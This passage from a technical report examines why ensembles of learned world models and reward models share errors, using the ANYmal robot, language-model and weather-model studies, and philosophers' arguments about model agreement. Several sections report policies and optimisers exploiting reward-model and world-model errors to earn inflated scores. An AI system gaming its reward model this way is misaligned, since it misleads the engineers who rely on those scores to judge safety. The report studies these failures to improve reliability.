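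Disagreement did reveal errors specific to one reward model. As the team optimised against a single model, the other models increasingly ranked the answers differently, especially if they came from a different pretrained network. Models from the same pretrained network tended to overrate the chosen answers too. Developers can therefore catch some errors by checking against a model kept out of the optimisation, but that model may share the error the optimiser has exploited.

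Afrin and Shihab tested an ensemble of five reward models, drawn from several model families, on 120 school mathematics problems with checkable answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the ensemble picked one. The chosen answer was correct for 10 percent of the problems when the ensemble used the plain average score and 10.8 percent when it added a disagreement penalty, a difference well within chance. About 37 percent of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. The ensemble chose slightly better than single reward models and overrated its choices less.

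The selection argument also applies to world models, because it depends only on the scores and their errors. The size of the effect may differ, because a world model's errors build up over a rollout, while a reward model scores a whole answer at once. World models usually have no common pretrained network, but the members of an ensemble often learn from the same recording, and ANYmal's members also share most of their parameters.

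Tests on world models themselves have had mixed results. Singh trained one policy in each of three single-network simulators of the ANYmal robot. The simulators had learned from the released recording. The three policies earned imagined returns of 3.8 to 5.1, against 2.1 for a policy trained in Li and colleagues' released ensemble. In the physics simulator, all three fell in every episode, while the ensemble-trained policy fell in 10 percent. The three policies' imagined states and commands were about seven times as far from the training data as those of a policy known to walk. The learned simulators predicted falls in at most 0.2 percent of imagined episodes.

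Singh then trained a five-member ensemble on the same data and added a disagreement penalty. One of the two resulting policies stood still, and the other fell in every episode. The ensemble predicted a fall within about 17 steps, so this was a different kind of failure. Lu and colleagues' tests on exploiting policies are closer to the selection argument, because the link between disagreement and error weakened on the cheetah but not on the hopper.

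*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found no sign that stronger optimisers exploit a world model more. In a simulated navigation task, every planner overestimated its return by about 2, whether it sampled plans at random or used the model's gradients to improve them. The paper attributes this optimism to its method of training value estimates, which favours high outcomes. But every planner selected plans by their predicted value, so the test does not show how much of the overestimate was caused by selection.

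### Shorter rollouts, new data and retraining

The survey *World Models* lists short rollouts as a common remedy for accumulated error. MOPO trains on rollouts of one or five steps, which for ANYmal would be at most a tenth of a second. This can work for training, apart from the problem of edge-of-reach states. But a safety property usually concerns a longer period, and a limit on falls within 20 seconds covers 1,000 steps. Checking many short rollouts from recorded states instead would cover only situations that the old policy reached. Short rollouts also do not solve the selection problem, since a shared error in a single step can be enough to get a plan selected.

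New data address the cause more directly. When an agent can act in the real environment, exploitation tends to correct itself, because the policy goes where the model's predictions are too optimistic and the model then learns from the worse real outcomes. *PROWL* (2026) speeds this up by training an adversarial policy to find the model's failures and then fine-tuning the model on them.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining on reward models. In each of four rounds, they collected new answers from the latest language model, had a larger model rate them in place of people, and trained a new reward model. Exploitation of the reward model decreased each round, especially when the reward model learned from the data of all rounds together. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a little exploitation remained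 after the fourth. The agents in *Biased Dreams* also collected new episodes throughout training, and their world models still overestimated reward.

Singh tried such a repair for ANYmal by training ensembles on data from a different physics simulator. The larger dataset had 6 million transitions, a quarter of them from policies trained in earlier learned simulators, including many that fell. One ensemble trained on it predicted the physics better than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet a policy that walks in the physics simulator fell in 39 percent of imagined episodes inside this ensemble, and in none inside the released model. Mistakes in training may explain part of this failure.

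Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released network on new physics data, with similar results. All 18 became more accurate at one and eight steps, but only two did at 100 steps, and 13 produced policies that failed to walk. New data can thus reduce errors in short tests without making long rollouts reliable.

In the offline case, engineers have no new data, and retraining on the same recording does not correct the shared error. They can hold back part of the recording to evaluate the finished policy, as *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* recommends for data-driven decisions. The evaluation gives more weight to recorded outcomes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the old one, so it needs recordings in which the old policy acted as the new one would. If the policies have a 50% chance of choosing the same action at each step, independently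 of the other steps, they match over 100 steps about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

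## What ensemble members share through data, architecture and training

Engineers who cannot collect new data could try to build members that make different mistakes. If the members' errors were independent, they would rarely all be wrong at once. But the members of an ordinary ensemble share recorded data, a network design and a training procedure, and any of these can cause them all to make the same error.

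### What independence means

Two accurate models make similar predictions because both are close to the truth, so independence has to concern errors rather than predictions. Two members are independent if, given the truth, knowing one member's error does not help anyone predict the other's. With y for the true next state and e₁ and e₂ for the two errors,

P(e₁, e₂ | y) = P(e₁ | y) · P(e₂ | y)

where the probabilities cover all the situations the robot may meet.

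Networks trained from separate random starts satisfy only a weaker condition. In a fixed situation, the individual parts dᵢ of their errors are unrelated because they come from separate training runs. But many situations can lead to the same next state. If one network predicts that state wrongly, the situation is more likely to be one that misleads all the networks, such as a slippery floor.

Suppose each of five members is wrong at 10 percent of points, where a point is one state and action. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong together at 0.1⁵ of points, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that a gap in the recorded data misleads all five at 5 percent of points, and that their other errors are independent. Each member is still wrong at 10 percent of points, so testing members individually gives the same result as before. But all five are wrong together at 5 percent of points, which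 is 5,000 times as often. Adding members cannot bring the figure below 5 percent. Reliability engineers call this kind of shared error a common-cause failure.

For the accuracy of an average, a formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as an *effective number* of members. If M errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M. The average of independent errors has variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal shows how many independent members would do as well:

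effective number = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

Seven ensemble members whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 7/(1 + 6 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent members. Adding more members with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

Calculations based on the effective number can underestimate how often all members are wrong together. In the example with the data gap, whether one member is wrong has a correlation of 0.47 with whether another is, so the five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. That number implies that all five are wrong together at about 2 percent of points, but they are actually all wrong at 5 percent.

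### Seven sources of shared error

The table lists common sources of shared error and four ways of making members differ. Each entry shows whether the change would stop the members from making the same mistake.

| Source | New random seeds | Resampled data | Different architectures | Separate datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the recording | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if one covers the gap |
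| Unrecorded variable | No | No | No | Yes, if its value differs between them |
| Faulty sensor | No | No | No | Yes, if they come from different sensors |
| Common structure or encoder | No | No | Yes | No |
| Same loss function | No | No | No | No |
| Same validation set | No | No | No | Yes, if each has its own validation set |
| Common pretraining | No | No | Only with separate pretraining | Only if the pretraining data differ too |

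Because the ANYmal recording contains no falls, every network must extrapolate from upright walking to predict what happens when the body tips over. New seeds or a different architecture may produce enough disagreement there to warn a planner, but they do not add the missing data on falls. Resampling does not add it either. *Focal plane wavefront control with model-based reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, describes a controller for a deformable mirror that trains each network on its own random subset of the observations, but no subset can include an event that is missing from the full dataset.

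Errors from such a gap can appear in models with very different designs. In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested three models that predict the forces on atoms. A simulation uses these forces to move the atoms step by step, so the models play much the same role as a robot's dynamics model. Their architectures differ, but their training data came mostly from atoms near equilibrium, where forces are small. The team simulated 1,000 compounds at high temperature to reach states far from equilibrium, and each model underestimated the forces in more than 90 percent of the compounds. Correcting a model with a single new data point removed much of the error, which confirms that the error was systematic.

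None of the 45 numbers in ANYmal's state describes the floor. If the robot walked only on dry floors during the recording, every member will predict a firm step on a wet one. An unrecorded variable can also lead members to reverse cause and effect. If a human operator slowed the robot down on wet tiles, slow commands and slips would occur together in the recording, and every member would learn that walking slowly makes the robot slip. More data of the same kind would only make them more confident in this error. Members trained separately on wet and dry floors would disagree, which would at least reveal that the state omits something.

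*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tests four types of world model, including an ensemble of three networks with different seeds, on a simulated robot that avoids obstacles using distance sensors. The sensors do not directly measure how the obstacles are moving. Across all four types, disagreement between predictions had a correlation of only 0.11 with closeness to an obstacle, and the correlation was slightly negative near moving obstacles. Penalising disagreement raised the collision rate from 26 to 34 percent, while penalising short distances to obstacles lowered it to 1 percent. Predictions can therefore agree even when the robot is in danger of a collision. Wang did not compare disagreement with prediction error, so the study does not show that the ensemble members made the same mistake. They may all have correctly predicted the position of an obstacle that the robot was about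 to hit.

A faulty sensor is harder to detect, because it also corrupts the test data. If the sensor in one knee reads two degrees too high, all members learn the wrong angle, and held-out data from the same robot confirm their predictions. Weather forecasting has a similar weakness. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940, and *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) notes that they remain tied to its characteristics. Researchers often use ERA5 to score the forecasts as well, so models can learn a defect in it and then be scored as correct for reproducing it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) found that the ranking of models on extreme heat depends on the data used to check them, and recommends always reporting the ranking together with those data.

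Network structure limits what any member can learn. ANYmal's networks take as input the last 32 states, which cover 0.64 seconds. If a motor weakens as it heats up over several minutes, no member can reliably infer this from so short a history, whatever its random seed. Sharing an encoder or trunk limits members further. Singh points out that the spread of ANYmal's five output layers cannot reflect any uncertainty that their shared trunk leaves out. Many climate models descend from the same earlier models, which raises the same concern.

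Design alone can make networks resemble each other. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared how language models represent text internally, on a scale where 1 means identical up to simple transformations. Untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore existed before training.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, measured how correlated the errors of different types of model are when the models are trained on the same data. They trained linear models, decision-tree methods and neural networks to predict Californian house prices. The errors of every pair were positively correlated, most strongly between similar types. On a set of small photographs, however, the errors of convolutional networks, which are designed for images, were only weakly correlated with those of the other types. Using different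 architectures can therefore make errors less correlated, but how much depends on the task.

The loss function that training minimises can make all members wrong in the same way, even with unlimited data. Suppose that a stumbling robot falls half the time and recovers half the time. Predicting the midpoint between the two outcomes gives the lowest average squared error, so every well-trained member predicts a half-fallen body, a state that almost never follows. Members that also predict a variance can show that the outcome is uncertain, but in ANYmal's ensemble the predicted variance is practically zero. Weather models trained on squared error also blur fine detail, as Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) report in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*. They cite an experiment in which changing only the loss function of one such model, GraphCast, reduced the smallest scale it could resolve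 from 1,250 to 160 kilometres.

Engineers also tend to select members on the same held-out data. For example, Yu and colleagues trained seven networks for MOPO and kept the five with the lowest error on a validation set. If that set contains only steady walking, a network's errors about slips don't affect whether it is kept. Selection may even make the remaining networks more alike, because it removes those that fit the validation set less well.

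Finally, suppose all members start from the same network, pretrained on simulated robots whose feet never slip. Training on an hour of walking on a dry floor would do little to correct this. The reward-model ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues did better when each member was pretrained separately. Li, Sarna and Lin fine-tuned several pretrained image networks on four datasets and found that a network that did poorly on one dataset tended to do poorly on the others. They compared overall error rates, so their results show that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses but not that they fail on the same images.

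### Evidence from programs and language models

Separate developers do not guarantee independent errors. Software engineers learned this from *N-version programming*, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and the computer takes a vote among the results. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of the assumption that such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the inputs, at least two versions failed, about ten times as many inputs as independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight versions failed. The students worked separately but from the same specification, and some inputs were hard for many of them to handle correctly.

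Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if models picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 71 models, the figures were 60 and 33 percent.

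Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. A model from Google and one from the company Writer had no publicly known link, yet they chose the same option on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

Random guessing may be too low a baseline, because question writers include wrong options that look right, and even models with nothing in common might choose the same one. A robot can likewise encounter dangerous situations that look safe, and if the members of its ensemble agree that such a situation is safe, their agreement misleads a user who relies on it, whether the error comes from what the models share or from the situation itself.

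*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. How much of this agreement is due to chance depends on how many models failed each question, because a question that only one model failed counts as full agreement. The average model answered 75 percent of the questions correctly, and the majority vote 84 percent. If errors were independent, the majority vote of 15 models with that average accuracy would be correct about 98 percent of the time. The best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. The vote did worse partly because it gave weaker models equal weight.

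Questions with numerical answers are closer to what a world model predicts. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from fifteen models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured each error in powers of ten.

The study separates the two senses of independence described above. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, the deviations of its answers from their average were practically uncorrelated. Across questions, however, the errors of two answers from the same model to the same question had a correlation of 0.91, because the model's average answer was itself wrong. Combining 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 percent. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction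 would have been 74 to 79 percent. Members of a world-model ensemble that differ only in their random seeds share errors in a similar way, although each has its own weights and so can vary more than repeated answers from one network.

Answers from different models had an error correlation of 0.59, so 30 of them are equivalent to 1.65 independent answers. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with teams that each used a single model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Fortuna and Bertalanič stress that the correlation does not show what causes it. Similar training text, the choice of questions and mistakes in the answer key could all contribute. They checked the key and flagged 5.5 percent of the questions, too few to explain most of the shared error.

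Forecasting shows why the definition of independence has to hold the truth fixed. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Spiro compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three are in effect one source with some noise. But each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the shared outcome makes the errors correlate even if the forecasts are independent. If three people who knew nothing about the questions independently picked probabilities around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the questions turned out yes, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. A test for independence would have to calculate the correlation separately for questions that turned out yes and questions that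 turned out no.

A related problem arose in the Fermi study, where all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After the team removed this trend, the average errors of different models still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

This evidence is indirect for world models, because programs and language models answer separate questions, while a world model predicts physical states that feed into its next prediction. But language models from different companies differ from each other in more ways than networks trained on one recording of one robot. If even those language models share many errors, the claim that a robot's ensemble members are independent needs a specific justification.

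### Shared errors in weather models

More direct measurements come from weather forecasting. A learned weather model is a world model without actions, since it predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. Garg and colleagues ran ten such models from 30 starting dates. Their architectures vary, but the models were trained mainly on the ERA5 dataset.

To measure how much error the ten models share, the team divided the squared error of the models' average forecast by the average squared error of the individual models. This ratio would be 0.1 if the models' errors were independent and equal in size. For the height at which air pressure falls to about half its surface value, a standard measure of large-scale weather, the ratio was 0.50 after one day and 0.62 after eight. Averaging the ten models therefore reduced squared error about as much as averaging two independent models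 would after one day, and 1.6 after eight.

By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the models' average squared error is the squared error of their mean prediction plus the spread of their predictions around that mean. Among the separately developed models, the spread made up half of the average squared error after one day and 38 percent after eight. In ANYmal's released ensemble, which has five output layers on one trunk, it made up less than 1 percent at one step. The systems differ too much for a clean comparison, but one would expect this gap if separately developed models share fewer errors than ANYmal's output layers do.

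Some of the shared error arises because weather is partly unpredictable. If the present state of the atmosphere doesn't determine whether a storm will turn north or south, ten excellent models will all miss by a similar amount. Garg and colleagues attribute much of the shared error to this, but their measurement does not separate it from the effects of shared data and loss functions. They also left out forecasts from physics-based models, which solve equations for the atmosphere instead of learning from ERA5. If the errors of physics-based models were as correlated with those of the learned models as the learned models' errors are with each other, unpredictable weather would be the more likely explanation.

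*Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) found that several AI weather and climate models predict temperatures that are too low for the present climate. It linked this shared error to their training data, which centre on a period 25 to 30 years before the one they predict, when the world was cooler. The models differ in where the error appears, so a common source need not produce identical errors. Two weather models, for example, were too cold almost only in their hottest predictions.

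Researchers disagree about whether learned weather models also fail together on record-breaking events, which lie outside the recorded range. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes an evaluation in which learned models mostly beat a leading physics-based forecast overall but did worse on record heat, cold and wind. *Beyond the record* (2026) objects that when a test counts only the events that turned out extreme, even a perfect forecast of the average will look too low. A fairer test is whether a model gave the record a reasonable probability. By that standard, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* found that learned models did better than the physics-based ensemble on record heat, though it does not rule out problems with extrapolation. Models that predict only an average can therefore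 agree on a value that is too low, while models that predict probabilities may still give adequate warning.

### Whether the world is the common cause

The best argument for relying on agreement is that models may converge because they have all learned about the same world. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea called the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as saying that networks trained on different data and for different purposes "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The claim is about representations, the internal numbers a network uses to encode its inputs. Two networks have similar representations if inputs with similar encodings in one also have similar encodings in the other.

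*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that representations converge across 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better a model predicted the energy of materials, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. One would expect this if models approach the same truth as they become more accurate.

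But Edamadaka and colleagues also found that, on structures very unlike their training data, nearly all models collapsed onto similar representations that contained little information. They attribute this to limits in the training data and in the models' built-in assumptions. In their study, training data influenced a model's representations more than its architecture did. Agreement among ensemble members can therefore be a good sign on inputs close to the training data, but far from that data it can mean that the members' representations all lack the same information.

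Later work has weakened the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared models' similarity scores with scores for randomly paired inputs. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater overall similarity in larger models largely disappeared, but growing agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the training procedure and objective determine which similarities appear reliably across separate runs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that models converge as overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what they converge to.

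*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a more modest reading, in which models converge on whatever generates their observations. For ANYmal, that includes the physics of a walking body, but also the behavior of the policy that controlled it, the floor it walked on and the sensors that measured it. Five members that had all learned this combination perfectly would agree, and their predictions would be correct as long as none of these factors changed.

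Both explanations predict agreement where the models are correct, so that agreement is not evidence for one over the other. Errors are more informative because the world can explain why models agree on the truth, but not why they err in the same direction, unless the errors come from chance events that no model could foresee. Kim and colleagues therefore counted only questions that both models got wrong.

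An experiment can also change the data while the world stays the same. For ANYmal, engineers could train members on recordings from different floors, old policies and sets of sensors, then compare their predictions for the same situation. If the members agree because of physics, they should still agree after the change. If their shared prediction changes with the recordings, the agreement came from the recordings. The reverse test keeps the members fixed, changes the world, for example by wetting the floor, and checks whether their shared prediction is still right. Both tests need measured outcomes, because agreement alone doesn't show whether it comes from physics or from the recordings.

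Materials scientists have carried out a version of the first test. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (2024) introduced a training set with many atoms far from equilibrium, the kind of data the three force models lacked. Models trained only on this set underestimated forces less, whatever their architecture. When the team fine-tuned them on the older kind of data, some of the error came back. The physics was the same throughout, so the error these models shared must have come largely from their data.

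## Whether agreement among dependent models confirms anything

Ensemble members that learn from the same recording are not independent, but their agreement could still be weak evidence. Since the 1960s, philosophers of science have debated whether such agreement confirms anything, first for mathematical models in ecology and later for climate models. Their works do not discuss learned ensembles, so the comparisons with ANYmal here are this report's own extension of their arguments.

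### Levins's robust theorems

Every ecological model simplifies, so a result may reflect the biology or just the simplifications. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If the models led to similar results, he called the result a robust theorem, and he concluded that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

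According to one such theorem, species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. This follows from a model with two kinds of environment, a model with a continuous range of environments, and a model that represents genes explicitly. The same article gives an example of misleading agreement. Two models implied that species with a high growth rate have smaller average populations. Levins traced this result to an unintended feature of both models: a high growth rate also made oversized populations crash faster. Adding predation to the simpler model can reverse the result.

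In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement of this kind is not evidence about the world. Levins's *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) summarises their three cases. If every model implies a result and scientists know that one of the models is true, the result is true. If they know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true, the shared implication does not prove the result. The first case is rare because all models simplify.

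Levins replied that a partly false model also has a true part. Let C be the core that all the models share, and V₁, V₂ and so on the parts that differ. If C implies the result R when combined with any one of the V's, then

C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ or …) together imply R.

If the variable parts cover every admissible alternative, one of them must hold, so the core C alone implies the result R. Agreement then shows that the result comes from the core and not from the simplifications. Observations are still needed to determine whether the core is true.

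When networks are trained from different random starts, the random start is the variable part and everything else is the core, including the recording, the network design and the training procedure. If a thousand such networks predict that ANYmal stays upright, the prediction almost certainly doesn't depend on the random start. But concluding that the real robot will stay upright also requires that the recording covers the situation and that the network can represent what happens in it. Both assumptions belong to the core, so agreement among the networks doesn't test them.

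### Parker's three conclusions

Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, asks what scientists may conclude when every model in an ensemble implies the same hypothesis. For example, two dozen climate models might all project that, under a given emissions scenario, the 2090s will be more than 2°C warmer than the 1890s. Scientists might conclude that the hypothesis is likely to be true, that they should be significantly more confident in it, or that their evidence for it is more secure. Each conclusion requires a condition besides agreement, and Parker finds that scientists could not show that the climate models of the time met any of these conditions.

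When all the models in an ensemble imply the same hypothesis, it is true if at least one of them is right about it. To conclude that the hypothesis is likely to be true, scientists therefore need reason to think that at least one model is probably right. They could have such a reason if the ensemble spans the full range of plausible models, or if such ensembles have usually included a correct model in the past. But climate ensembles are collections of whatever models research groups have built, and nobody knows where the range of plausible models ends. Past performance is also a weak guide, because climate hypotheses concern decades or centuries to come and modellers often adjust their models to fit past data.

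The five members of ANYmal's ensemble do not span the plausible range either, but engineers can easily check their performance. The robot can record its true next state 50 times a second, and an hour of walking contains 1,800 separate two-second stretches. Engineers can count how often at least one member predicted the outcome closely enough. This count is a guide only to conditions like those of the test. The recording contains no falls, so for a plan that might tip the robot over, the engineers are in much the same position as climate scientists.

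For the second conclusion, increased confidence, Parker examines three arguments. One uses Bayes' rule. If H is the hypothesis and A is the fact that all the models agree on it, then

P(H | A) / P(not H | A) = [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)].

The odds on H after seeing the agreement equal the prior odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the first bracket on the right. Agreement therefore raises the probability of H only if agreement is more likely when H is true than when H is false. If it is equally likely in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the probability does not change.

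Suppose that before consulting the ensemble, engineers give a plan a 90 percent chance of keeping the ANYmal robot upright. If the plan is safe, there is a 95 percent chance that all five models in the ensemble predict "upright". How much their agreement should raise the engineers' confidence then depends on how often all five would predict "upright" for a plan that ends in a fall.

| Chance that all five predict "upright" if the robot will fall | Likelihood ratio | Probability of staying upright, given agreement |
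|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 90% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 94.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 99.4% |
| 0.86% | 110 | 99.9% |

To bring the risk of a fall down to one in a thousand, the members would have to miss fewer than one fall in a hundred. Estimating that miss rate requires falls, in reality or in a trusted simulator. Singh's three single-network simulators of ANYmal are a discouraging example, because they predicted falls in at most 0.2 percent of episodes for policies that always fell in the physics simulator. For policies like these, a prediction of "upright" has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.998, or about 1.002. This is close to the worst case, because each policy was tested in the same network it had trained in.

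In the climate case, Parker argues that scientists cannot show that the ratio is well above 1. The models all omit some relevant processes and simplify others in similar ways, and their errors are correlated, so they might also agree on a false hypothesis.

Another argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows. Climate models do not err independently, and Parker regards the evidential value of their individual results on such questions as largely unknown. The members of a learned ensemble have the same problem with independence. (A later book, Parker (2024), *Climate Science*, develops a form of robustness analysis based on jury theorems. It also explains why climate scientists have begun to give models unequal weights.)

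The third argument treats the models as a sample from a larger collection. If a random sample agrees, most of the collection probably agrees too. Climate models are not a random sample, since researchers use the ones that exist. But separately trained members of a learned ensemble are a random sample of the networks that this training procedure could produce from this recording, because a computer picks their random starts. If all five predict "upright", most of the other networks probably would too. This conclusion is only about the networks, which may all share the same error about the robot.

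The last of the three conclusions, greater security, comes from the philosopher Kent Staley. Evidence is more secure if it would survive the failure of one of the assumptions behind it. A second model can add security if its assumptions could hold even if one of the first model's assumptions is false. This presupposes that the first model's result was evidence, which Parker doubts in the climate case. For ANYmal, one-step predictions of ordinary walking are certainly evidence, because engineers have tested them. But the assumptions behind all five members fail together if the sensors are faulty or the floor has changed, so the members' agreement mainly protects against a bad random start.

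Parker's negative conclusion concerns hypotheses that scientists consider unsettled. The expectation that the world will keep warming is also supported by basic physics, observations and simpler models, so it does not depend on agreement between complex models.

### Lloyd's common causal core

Climate scientists often rely on agreement among models. *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd 2015) cites a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles doing so since 1990. Lloyd argues that the practice is sound when agreement is part of a larger body of evidence, and calls this combination "model robustness".

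The main example is the warming of the twentieth century. Fourteen climate models that include greenhouse gases, run in 58 simulations, reproduced the observed rise of about 0.8°C. They represent clouds and the mixing of the oceans differently, but all share a *causal core*, the equations for how greenhouse gases absorb and emit radiation. Lloyd's argument has four parts:

1. The core produces the warming in combination with many different versions of the other parts.
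2. The core has support from elsewhere, beginning with John Tyndall's laboratory experiments on gases in the nineteenth century.
3. Each version of the other parts has some observational support of its own, although nobody knows which version is best.
4. The predicted warming matches the measurements, including its pattern across the globe and at different heights in the atmosphere.

Each model is then a separate test of the core. If only one model had matched the record, its treatment of clouds might have been the reason. Because the match persists across models that treat clouds differently, the core becomes a better explanation of it. For Lloyd, any variety in the models' other parts adds some support, even if the models are not independent in the way that separate measuring instruments are.

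The comparison group, five models without greenhouse gases run in 19 simulations, also agreed with one another, but on temperatures that were too low for the late twentieth century. Because the models in each family agreed, measurements were needed to distinguish the correct family from the wrong one.

One weakness of Lloyd's argument is that a match with past temperatures counts for less if modellers adjusted the models to achieve it. Lloyd quotes the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl's remark that many see the match as reassuring, and notes that Kiehl then criticises the inference. The argument also supports the models' shared core and its explanation of past warming more directly than an untested prediction about the future. Parker's doubts concern such predictions, so they are compatible with Lloyd's position.

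ANYmal's ensemble lacks most of what this argument needs. Its members share a core, the trunk that contains most of their parameters, but the trunk's only support is its fit to recorded data, whereas Tyndall's experiments had nothing to do with climate models. The members differ in their output layers, and no bench test could support one random initialization over another. Their short-term predictions do match measurements, which gives them some of the fourth kind of support.

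Engineers could build an ensemble that fits Lloyd's account better. Its members could all use the equations of rigid-body mechanics, which have centuries of independent support, but differ in how they represent friction and the motors. Engineers could test each friction model on real floors and each motor model on a bench. If all the members predicted that the robot stays upright, and had predicted earlier falls correctly, their agreement would suggest that the prediction follows from the shared mechanics rather than from one doubtful friction model.

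### Dethier's case for weak conditions

Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, rejects the common diagnosis that agreement fails because climate models are not independent enough. The argument splits the likelihood ratio into two factors. Let eᵢ be the result of model i and E all the results together. Then

P(E | H) / P(E | not H) = [S(E, H) / S(E, not H)] × ∏ P(eᵢ | H) / P(eᵢ | not H)

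where ∏ means that the ratios of the individual models are multiplied together. S(E, H) is P(E | H) divided by the product of the individual probabilities P(eᵢ | H). It measures how much likelier the results are to occur together, if H is true, than they would be if they were independent.

Agreement among models confirms a hypothesis if two conditions hold. First, each model must be at least slightly more likely to give its result if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Second, shared errors must not explain the agreement so much better than the hypothesis does that they cancel the support from the individual results. Dethier considers both conditions easy to meet. A shared simplification is normally a reason to widen the margin of error around a prediction, and rarely a reason to think the models point away from the truth.

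In Dethier's numerical example, ten models agree on a hypothesis H. Each model is only 1.5 times as likely to support H if H is true as if it is false, and the models' clustering is five times as likely if H is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 12, which would raise the probability of H from 50 percent to 92 percent. Dethier calls these assumptions, if anything, overly pessimistic.

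Treating near-copies as independent overstates how much their agreement confirms H. Ten copies of one program always give the same answer as each other, whether H is true or false, so their agreement provides only as much evidence as one copy's answer, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The first factor in the formula is then 0.026 instead of 0.2. The next table shows the result for five members that each predict "upright" for 60 percent of safe plans and 40 percent of plans that end in a fall, with a starting probability of 50 percent.

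| Relation between the members | All five predict "upright", safe plan | All five predict "upright", plan that ends in a fall | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the plan is safe, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7.8% | 1.0% | 7.6 | 88% |
| Identical | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Independent on safe plans, identical on falls | 7.8% | 40% | 0.19 | 16% |

Dependent models can therefore confirm a claim, but identical ones confirm it no more than one model would. In the last row, agreement is evidence *against* safety, even though each member is better than chance, because the members raise separate false alarms about safe plans but miss the same falls. Parker also warns that models that are each more reliable than chance may be more likely to agree on a false hypothesis than on a true one.

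Dethier replies that scientists would have found a defect this serious when they tested the climate models. Instead, they found that errors tend to be large where the models disagree. Learned ensembles pass similar tests near their training data. But for the simulated cheetah with random actions, Vakalis found almost no relation between disagreement and error, and nobody can test how ANYmal's ensemble members handle falls using a recording that contains none. Dethier's presumption in favour of the models depends on thorough testing, so it does not extend to situations that engineers have not tested.

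A planner can also make agreement uninformative. Suppose it discards every plan for which any member of the ensemble predicts a fall, and submits one of the rest to the engineers. Every member will then predict no fall for the submitted plan, whether or not it is safe, so their agreement adds nothing to what the engineers know from the planner's rule. The engineers need to know how often submitted plans fail. Climate scientists do not have this problem, because nobody searches through possible futures for one on which all the models agree.

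### "The robot stays upright" and "the error is under 2 cm"

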